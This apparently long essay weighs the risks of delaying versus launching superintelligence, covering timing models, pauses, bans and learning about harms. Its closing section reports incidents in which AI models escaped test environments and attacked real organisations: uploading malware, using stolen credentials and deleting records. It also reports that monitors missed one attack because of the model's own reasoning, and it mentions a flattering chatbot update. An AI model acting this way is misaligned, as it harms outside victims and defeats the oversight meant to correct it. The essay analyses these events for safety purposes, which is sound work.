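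Another problem with the surgery analogy is that patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation. Häggström thinks that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. When Kulveit made a similar point, Bostrom replied that an analysis of the options can inform a choice whoever makes it, as it would for a patient. He is right, but this means that his numbers can't show that a company or government may take the risk on everyone's behalf.

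Another objection is that death may not be the worst outcome. The commenter cousin_it suggested that powerful people might gain control of a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another commenter replied that this would make no economic sense once machines were better than people at everything, but cousin_it thought that some people want to dominate others for its own sake. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the 97 percent threshold would fall to about 49 percent. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

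### A person's death and humanity's capacity to correct

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. In response, a forum reader compared a launch that has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, so the simple model treats the two launches as equally good. But the second would leave about 240 million survivors, who could rebuild and try to avoid the same mistake, while the first would most likely leave nobody.

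Bostrom replied that there may be moral differences between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress, and that some egalitarians would object to such unequal outcomes. Those are reasons to think the second launch is worse, but it is still better in one respect, because humanity keeps its capacity to correct mistakes.

Deaths during a delay are final for those who die, but they leave others able to end the delay. If governments lifted a ban in 2150, humanity would have corrected its error, but hardly anyone alive today would benefit. The claim that excessive caution preserves the capacity to correct errors is therefore true of humanity, but it offers little comfort to individuals who die before the correction. On a strictly person-affecting view, that capacity has value only for people still alive when someone uses it.

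A catastrophe, however, could also kill the people who would die during a delay. About 620 million people would die in a ten-year delay at today's rate, but if launching now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a fifth of them would, on average, have died in the launch instead. Most people now alive would survive the delay and would benefit if it made the launch safer. Even counting only existing people, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 20 to about 13 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, cutting it to 46 percent is enough, because those who die waiting would have had only an even chance of surviving an immediate launch.

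Under the timing rule, a person's interests can differ greatly from humanity's. The table applies the approximate version of the rule to different yearly risks, again assuming that research removes 10 percent of the remaining danger each year.

| Who faces the risk of waiting | Yearly risk | Launch risk at which to stop waiting | Wait from 50% | Wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with about ten years left | 10% | 49% | 3 months | None |
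| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years | 5 months |
| Existing people, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 7% | 19 years | 10 years |
| Humanity, if other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 29 years |

People can take a position between the extremes. One forum reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years longer. So his case for launching early depends on giving future generations almost no weight.

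People wouldn't share this sacrifice equally, though. In the model, about 24 percent of them die during the 11-year delay, while the rest get a much safer launch. In reality, those who died would mostly be old or ill, and although the average loss is 10 percent, they would lose all of the longer life they might have had. A defender of delay can say that humanity as a whole will still be able to correct its mistakes, but has to admit that these people bear the loss.

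The longest waits in the table also depend on humanity being fairly safe from other dangers during the delay. If those dangers had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, instead of 0.1 percent, the best wait for an initial risk of 50 percent would fall from 38 years to about 17.

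## Can waiting itself destroy the ability to correct mistakes?

The reply to the symmetry objection depends on people still being able to notice that they have been too cautious and change course. They might not be able to if another catastrophe strikes during the delay, a less careful rival builds the technology first, the conditions for building it safely disappear, or the delay never ends.

### Another catastrophe during the delay

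Waiting exposes humanity to state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which add up over time. A step risk instead comes from making a transition, however long the transition takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which takes this distinction from Bostrom's earlier work, treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. The danger would rise sharply when someone created it and then probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes. A delay might make that step safer, but state risks would add up in the meantime, and humanity might have to take other dangerous steps without a superintelligence's help.

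Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage of technology that lasts a hundred years at today's pace, with a 0.2 percent chance of extinction each year. The total risk is about 18 percent. At twice the pace it is about 10 percent, and at half the pace it is about 33 percent. Now suppose the danger comes instead from ten risky inventions, each with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. The total risk is again about 18 percent, but the pace doesn't change it.

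Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the first kind of case to argue that faster progress can make humanity safer in the long run. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, and the total is

the sum, over all levels, of yearly risk at that level × years spent there.

Faster progress means fewer years at each stage of progress, so it lowers the total risk even if people reach a more dangerous period sooner. But if the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast progress is.

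Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model because it fixes the yearly risk at a level above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong.

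This is a good argument against stopping forever, but a much weaker one against stopping for ten years. In one of their numerical examples, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and rising slowly, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Standing still for ten years would lower it by about the same amount, so a pause would offset the added danger if it cut the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point.

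Nearly all of the state risk is man-made. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, or less than one in 8,700 over a century. The dangers that matter during a pause are man-made ones such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the AI systems people already use.

In their model, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier one, the yearly risk rises at first and then falls as richer societies spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that, in an early version of the argument, faster growth makes each year more dangerous but reduces the number of dangerous years. In the 2024 version, the danger grows with technology itself rather than with consumption. This answers one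 of Thorstad's objections, but the model still assumes that governments choose their safety policies well.

It also assumes that everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where this fails. In it, safety measures improve on their own schedule, regardless of other technology, and the yearly risk is the level of dangerous technology divided by the square of the elapsed time. Humanity may survive if the technology less than doubles each time the elapsed time doubles, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster than that. Most advocates of an AI pause think the world is in this kind of situation.

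For step risks, the authors found that acceleration can raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. It raises the total if running two risky experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after the other. If all the danger comes from taking steps, the safest course is to stop taking them.

The real world has both kinds of risk, and in a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of progress with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This doesn't refute the case for pausing, because the present speed could be well above the safest one, and a pause in one technology is a long way from zero progress. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, nevertheless treated the conclusion as a refutation and told its readers that risk "is outrun" rather than eliminated by waiting. Trammell and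 Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and they support measures to reduce risk if these are well targeted and don't slow progress in general very much.

A catastrophe could also leave survivors but destroy the institutions managing the pause. Some people who favour caution worry that if a treaty collapsed along with the world order that produced it, the states that emerged might race to build superintelligence in much worse conditions than today's. Others answer that a world able to uphold a pause for centuries could probably prevent a nuclear war too. This argument has some force, since the great powers would have to be on reasonable terms to maintain the pause, but it is less reassuring about a pandemic that a small group might start.

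The length of the delay matters most. If other dangers add between 1 and 3 percentage points of extinction risk every decade, a ten-year pause is easy to justify when the risk from AI is large. Over 200 years, the same dangers would bring the total risk to between 18 and 46 percent, as high as many estimates of the AI risk the pause was supposed to prevent.

### A less careful rival

When one company or country stops, others may carry on. Bostrom says a pause could fail if work moved to less scrupulous developers, to less cooperative states or underground. An exemption for national security could also move it into military programmes, with less outside oversight. If one of these groups then launched an unsafe superintelligence, someone else's caution would have helped cause an error of haste.

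A head start gives a careful developer some time. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled what a careful developer could do with such a lead. The model starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. If the leader stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up. These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments,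 and Gan stresses that they aren't estimates. Gan also mentions surveys of AI researchers whose median answers put the danger far lower, at 5 to 10 percent.

In the model, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, so a year-long pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the developer also switched the computing power it had used to build stronger models to safety research, the risk would fall to about 15 percent. But the 40 percent is another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chose the 8.3 percent to match it. The model shows how much a year could help if safety research is that productive, but it gives no evidence that safety research is.

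Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the danger below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three leading companies and to reach every stage of development no more than a year late. No plan can do both if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's model assumes. The regulator then has to accept more danger or let the rival catch up. Gan represents the rival as a fixed deadline, so the model can't show how a real rival would respond to a pause.

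Two other papers do model the response. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failed launch ruins both sides. Suppose a launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, whoever launches. A country that holds back faces the same 20 percent when its rival launches, and it also loses the race. Because the danger is the same either way, both sides ignore it in deciding when to launch.

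This explains why fear alone might not stop a race, but the danger is irrelevant to the leader's decision only if the rival will launch anyway and both launches are equally risky. The danger matters if holding back makes the rival more likely to hold back too, or if the leader can use the time to make a launch safer. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm and having the winner share the prize.

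In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine the first of these possibilities. They start from a public discussion in January 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. In their model, two firms advance a technology that never becomes less dangerous as it improves. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If finding out takes a long time, or if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be reckless, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Better monitoring can even make things worse at first, because each firm loses less by carrying on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

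So the risk of being overtaken is a serious objection to a long pause by one developer, but it doesn't rule out a short one, even one longer than the developer's lead. Suppose a careful developer's launch has a 30 percent risk now and a 20 percent risk in a year, while a careless rival's launch would have a 50 percent risk. Waiting a year is safer than launching now only if the chance that the rival launches first is below one in three.

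The usual answer is to stop the rivals too. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little less than some well-known models of 2025 needed. The coalition would monitor any group of more than 16 advanced chips and restrict chip exports. It could use sanctions against governments that refused to join, and might even disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues admit that they can't predict how well this would work. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to decide whether to trust the agreement or abandon it and build superintelligence themselves. Bostrom adds that accusations of cheating could start a conflict, which would increase the state risk of waiting.

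### A moment that may not come back

Some conditions that make AI easier to control now may not last. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, and they need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Scher and colleagues expect control to become harder as chips spread and governments start secret projects. They also report that each year, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third. After ten years at that rate, developers would need almost 60,000 times less computing power.

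A pause that stopped large training runs but allowed this research to continue could therefore destroy the means of control. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which the pause holds until someone can run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern it. In a milder case, governments lift the pause and developers use ten years of accumulated chips and methods at once. AI then improves much faster than it would have without a pause, and people have less time to react.

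Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict the research as well. They say they aren't excited about this, since restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they think the alternative is to monitor ordinary people's computers, which might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. If they are right, a pause must cover research to leave people better able to control the technology.

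People can also wait too long to pause. In Gan's model, the value of pausing for one more month is

(safety gained that month × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over time. A cumulative hazard H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent corresponds to about 1.386. At the start, the value of a month is

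0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117.

A one-month pause at that point would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. The benefit of a one-month pause then shrinks, and after month 15.9 pausing makes a catastrophe more likely. By then the newest system is itself dangerous to keep running, and there is less future danger for research to reduce. The turning point comes at month 16.7 if the developer moves its research computing into safety during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it uses all its computing power to serve customers.

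These figures again depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, but the date when pausing stops being worthwhile depends less on the 75 percent than one might expect. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and the other assumptions stayed the same, the first month would be worth only about 0.009, but the date would not change, because the benefit and the danger of standing still would shrink in proportion.

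This is mainly an argument for pausing early. In the model, a developer that pauses in month 17 does more harm than good, but only because it keeps running its newest system during the pause. If it could still turn that system off and go back to an older one, most of the danger of pausing late would disappear.

Gan's result seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late, when researchers can study a system that is nearly ready to launch. Gan also tested assumptions that favor a later pause. If safety research became three times as productive over the 18 months, starting the pause at once was still best. If, in addition, half of what researchers learned at the start was useless by the end, the best time to start a year-long pause was month 9.2. Pausing then cut the risk by about 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start.

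Three percentage points is a small gain from relying on people to stop later. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* predicts that developers who plan to stop at the last minute will be under too much pressure to assess the risk rationally, because they will be weighing a certain loss of profits against a merely possible catastrophe. The effect of pausing too early is less clear. Bostrom worries that people would decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. He also thinks that warnings could lose credibility if governments ignored them and nothing went wrong. Losing the willingness to pause could be very harmful, but people can regain it if the danger doesn't arrive first.

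### A delay that never ends

The pauses that restrain rivals most are also the hardest to end. Bostrom points out that if only the leading developer pauses, the pause ends automatically once competitors catch up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence unacceptable. A strict worldwide ban stops development everywhere, and Bostrom thinks this kind of pause is the most likely to become permanent.

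A delay can become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Governments could do the same each time a launch date came around. Even perfectly consistent people could postpone a launch forever if those in charge were always healthy and had decades left to live, because each generation of leaders would have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if one country or an international body controls the timing.

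Endless postponement of this kind is a serious mistake if the technology is safe, but each generation could still correct it by deciding to go ahead. People lose that ability only if something also removes their power to make the decision or their ability to carry it out.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a ban would last. In *This Time Is Always Different*, he argues that people have often blocked big changes, usually in one region and with bad results, and that outside forces have sometimes unblocked them. He says that no committee with the power to hold back a change until it seemed good has ever gone on to allow it, and that such committees have typically blocked the change indefinitely.

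Drug regulators look like an exception to Hanson's warning, since they keep new medicines off the market until they are satisfied with the tests, and then approve many of them. He could fairly answer that one medicine is a small change and that companies lobby hard for its approval. Whatever the history of earlier restrictions shows, his warning is most worrying for a worldwide ban, because there would be no outside forces to help lift it.

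Scher and colleagues think that their conditional halt might last for decades. They suggest lifting it when researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years, experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first, they add. These conditions are sensible, but each extra one gives people another reason to wait, and some may be hard to meet during a halt. Researchers would have to build their record on systems weak enough for the agreement to allow, and sceptics could always say that success with those systems proves nothing about a superintelligence.

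### An enforcing power that entrenches itself

A ban could also outlast its purpose because the people enforcing it have become too powerful to remove. One of the failures Bostrom lists is that enforcing a pause might require a strong control apparatus, which could push the world toward totalitarianism. Hanson calls the powers that a global pause would need "scary huge". He had earlier criticized a proposal that humanity spend centuries deciding what it values before doing anything irreversible. In that criticism, which *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes, he argued that many small choices add up to irreversible change within a few decades, so preventing it would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

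Halting superintelligence would restrict much less than halting all irreversible change. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to restrict. Governments already inspect nuclear facilities and limit what scientists may publish about nuclear weapons, and this hasn't led to a world dictatorship. But if the ban failed to stop the research, building dangerous AI would take less and less computing power, and enforcers would need to watch more and more people.

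Scher and colleagues accept that someone could misuse their system, but believe that continuing the race carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, perhaps between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a ban could produce a dictatorship, but it is less persuasive if the alternative is a slower and more closely regulated race.

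The agreement would also leave existing AI in use, and the paper itself warns that governments can use AI for surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression. Past dictatorships needed many people to watch everyone else, and some of those people eventually changed sides. A government that used AI for this instead might be much harder to remove. People would survive and might know that the ban was a mistake, but those who wanted to end it would be unable to.

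### A society that stops innovating

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but progress on most others came to depend on it. If AI is similarly becoming the source of nearly all growth, stopping it would stop nearly all technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner predict that permanent stagnation would make catastrophe certain. In their model with government policy, catastrophe is also certain if growth continues but becomes too slow.

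Even if stagnation would eventually end in catastrophe, that could take a long time. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century of stagnation and a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, so a society that stopped innovating would usually have a long time to start again. The comparison with electricity also makes the halt sound broader than the one Scher and colleagues propose. Their halt would let people keep existing AI systems and develop specialised ones, such as self-driving cars. Science progressed for centuries without advanced AI and could continue to do so.

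More seriously, people might no longer want to start again. Bostrom suggests that a pause could cause a recession and lower people's expectations of the future, so that they come to see the world as a fight over limited resources. A poorer and more hostile society might be less able to agree on anything, including when to end the pause.

### Does a ban have to survive every year?

Defenders of caution argue that a ban is unlikely to be permanent because governments have to uphold it every year, whereas a launch that kills everyone has to happen only once. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone lifts the ban, it has only a 13 percent chance of lasting a century (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The table gives the result for other yearly chances.

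| Yearly chance that the ban ends | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | 20 years |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 50 years |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 100 years |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 200 years |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 1,000 years |

As long as the yearly chance of the ban ending stays above some fixed positive level, it will end eventually if humanity survives. The same arithmetic makes catastrophe certain under permanent stagnation, but here it supports caution.

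But the yearly chance of lifting a ban may fall over time, as the people who remember why anyone wanted the technology die and the officials who enforce the ban gain experience and allies. Suppose the chance starts at 2 percent and halves every 20 years. The ban then has about a 55 percent chance of lasting forever. This ban is no harder to lift in its first year than the one in the table, so people could easily mistake one for the other when they adopt it.

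They might also have been wrong from the start about the yearly chance that someone lifts the ban. Suppose they think there is an 80 percent chance that the yearly figure is 2 percent and a 20 percent chance that the ban is locked in and nobody will ever lift it. The ban then has a 31 percent chance of lasting a century, compared with 13 percent if the yearly figure were certain to be 2 percent. If the ban does last that long, the chance that it is locked in rises from 20 to 65 percent. Each decade that a ban survives is therefore some evidence that people have lost the ability to end it.

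Under this answer, any end to a ban also counts as a correction. A ban could end because governments have learned the technology is safe, but it could also end because a reckless state breaks it or a war destroys the agreement. Suppose a superintelligence would be too dangerous to build for another 50 years. If the ban had a 2 percent chance of ending each year, it would have a 64 percent chance of ending too soon. Defenders can't answer worries about permanence by saying the ban is fragile and then rely on it to restrain rivals. They need a ban that is unlikely to be lifted while the danger lasts and more likely to be lifted once the danger has passed, and that requires people who are still able to learn whether it has passed.

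We can reasonably hope to correct most forms of excessive caution, because the people are still there and can relearn any skills they have lost. But a worldwide regime that nobody can remove would damage the ability to correct mistakes almost as much as extinction would, and if it lasted, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

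## Which errors of haste can be corrected?

With most technologies, haste hasn't destroyed people's ability to correct mistakes. Steam boilers exploded, early jet airliners broke up in the air and doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women. Each time, people found out what had gone wrong and changed the design or the rules. Defenders of caution therefore need to explain which errors of haste are different, and why some errors with AI might be among them.

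### Trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly through trial and error. He criticised the opposite policy, "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until they can show that it will do no harm. He thought that people learn what is harmful largely by trying things, and that the knowledge and wealth they gain help them cope with and recover from dangers nobody predicted, an ability he called resilience. He accepted that prevention makes sense for dangers people can predict well, but argued that a society that guards against a long list of imagined dangers has less to spend on those that occur.

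Trial and error works only while the errors are survivable. Wildavsky recommended making many small trials so that each mistake would also be small. This is good advice for a new pesticide, which a farmer can try on one field, but it helps less with an engineered virus, which could leak from one small laboratory and spread around the world. Our survival so far doesn't prove that future errors will be survivable either, because if an earlier error had killed everyone, nobody would be here to observe it.

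So Wildavsky is right about most technologies, and probably about much of AI. Even Scher and colleagues, who want to halt work on superintelligence, say that bans usually aren't the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. They make an exception for AI capable enough to disempower humanity permanently.

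### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Even when an error is survivable, a cautious regulator might prefer to find it before many people use the technology. Whether the regulator can do so depends on how people learn about the harms. Information may arrive as time passes, however little anyone uses the technology (learning by waiting), or people may discover the harms only by using it (learning by doing).

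*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models learning by waiting. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors can switch back, but the rest are stuck with the new technology and its damage.

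In one example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would be stuck with it. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster therefore makes people more confident that none is coming, and after 40 such years they put the chance of one at about 3 percent. The safest sectors should switch first and the most dangerous last. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

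A better technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage in the sectors that can't give it up. At the paper's discount rate of 4 percent, damage that starts at $1 a year and continues forever adds up to about $71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. By the paper's formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones should wait much longer. Where the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

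Acemoglu and Lensman warn that these figures are hugely uncertain. Their result also depends on people learning about the technology equally fast whether everyone uses it or nobody does. They defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

Another economist, Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and uses a two-period model to show what happens without it. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted, so they learn nothing if they don't adopt it at all.

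Suppose that a period of full use is worth 100 if the technology is safe and −300 if it is harmful. The table applies Gans's assumptions to these numbers, without discounting, and shows the highest chance of harm at which some use in the first period is worthwhile.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw the technology | If they can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | 25% | 25% |
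| By waiting, with tests certain to find any harm | 25% | 14% |
| By doing | 40% | 29% |

If people can withdraw the technology and learn only by using it, they should try it even when the chance of harm is 39 percent. They expect to lose 56 in the first period but gain 61 in the second, because they will continue only if the technology proves safe. If they can't withdraw it, they should still try it when the chance of harm is somewhat above 25 percent, but only on a limited scale. When the chance is 20 percent, they should adopt two-thirds of the possible uses at first, because any use they adopt will continue even if it proves harmful. Learning by doing is thus a reason for pessimists to try the technology and, when adoption is irreversible, for optimists to adopt less of it at first.

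The two papers disagree more about where information about harms comes from than about caution, and the answer probably differs from harm to harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, but they can't easily show how students and teachers will change their habits over several years or what a social media algorithm will do once everyone uses it, the two examples Gans gives. Acemoglu and Lensman agree that early use might teach people something, but leave that possibility for later research.

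Neither model is about extinction. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and in his model someone is always around in the second period to act on what was learned. If the technology killed everyone, using it would reveal the harm just as reliably, but no one would be left to use the information.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a firm decides how far to develop or deploy a technology. It learns by going further and by letting time pass, and sometimes it needs both, because a side effect may appear only at a large scale and after several years. The regulator knows no more than the firm, often knows less, and can't tell what the firm has learned. The firm is more willing than society to take risks, either because it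 would get an outsized share of the gains or because others would bear much of the harm.

The solution is a speed limit. In each period, the regulator forbids the firm to take the technology further than the regulator itself would, given what it knows, and otherwise leaves the firm alone. The regulator raises or lowers the limit in later plans as evidence comes in, but never below the level the technology has already reached.

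This works even though the regulator is badly informed. A firm that stays below the limit is giving up immediate gains, so it must see some value in holding back. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so any reason that persuades it to slow down is an even stronger reason for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, on average, society does at least as well as if the regulator had set the pace directly. At least when the technology advances in a finite number of steps, this is the only policy with the same worst-case guarantee that the regulator would always have reason to stick to later.

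The model makes the strong assumption that the level of a technology can never fall. Regulators can stop it from rising, but a dangerous technology keeps doing harm at the level it has reached. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) give the example of bombs, which people will always know how to build once they have learned.

This is too pessimistic for a service that a company can switch off, but too optimistic for loss of human control. In the model, the regulator can always forbid the next step and the firm always obeys, so development can be stopped at any level of the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a version in which a dangerous technology becomes safer over time, as it might through safety research. That strengthens the case for a limit, but this version still assumes that the regulator can stop the firm.

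### From faulty products to loss of control

The easiest AI error to correct is a flawed product that runs only on its developer's computers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of its release, after users complained that it flattered them excessively. Withdrawal doesn't undo the harm to someone who has already followed bad advice, but it stops the harm from growing. But if the worst outcome is bad enough, withdrawal has to work almost every time, as in the worked example with a recall.

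A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, but it can decide not to publish the next model's weights. This is close to what Koh and Sanguanmoo assume. The developer also loses control over how people run the copies. On its own service, it can filter dangerous requests and watch for misuse, but people who run their own copies can leave out the filters. The same happens if thieves steal weights that the developer never published.

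Social dependence is harder to classify because it builds up slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove the models, even if they clearly harm learning. "Impossible" seems too strong, since many governments have banned phones from classrooms after years of use. Dependence is worse when people have lost the skills or equipment to manage without the technology. Gans recommends funding research on several kinds of AI, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant kind proves harmful. He mentions nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors.

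*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how dependence on AI could become permanent. People can take back decisions they have delegated to AI as long as they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions able to change the arrangement. If all three wore away, humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden disaster, possibly while remaining prosperous, and the mistake might not have happened on any single day.

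The third premise is mainly about loss of human control to an AI that resists correction. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that people who predict this loss must defend every step of the argument by explaining why a failure would spread, why attempts to stop it would fail, and why survivors couldn't recover. Humans live in many places and conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave some of them able to rebuild. The demand is fair, and evidence that an AI has done serious damage doesn't meet it. But it applies to anyone who wants to estimate the risk, including those who think someone would surely manage to switch the AI off.

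### What happened when AI models broke into real systems

Some incidents in 2026 tested how well developers correct mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations.

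The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said everything was simulated and they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two victims it could reach hadn't detected anything by then either. The search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

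No person stopped any of the attacks while they were happening, though each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of work. The model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code for programmers. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, and the model had used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company and continued. An unreleased research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

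Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of the problem, told the people affected within days, and later tightened its monitoring and its rules for outside testing firms. But these measures mostly keep the problem from happening again. Companies can change stolen passwords, but they can't make stolen data secret again. Opus 4.7 had also deleted records, which a victim can restore only if it kept a copy.

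Anthropic's first explanation was also partly wrong. In July, it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real didn't change its behaviour much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. If Anthropic had kept its first explanation, it might have repaired the test environment without correcting the models' behaviour.

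In a simulated version of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. That is progress, but Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the problem. Some of its new monitoring tools would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the situation as having no real stakes.

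*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists three kinds of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. In Anthropic's case, the audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious and nobody was monitoring the tests closely enough to intervene, so correcting the error depended on the investigation. Errors must be detected before they can be corrected, and the institute found in a separate report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

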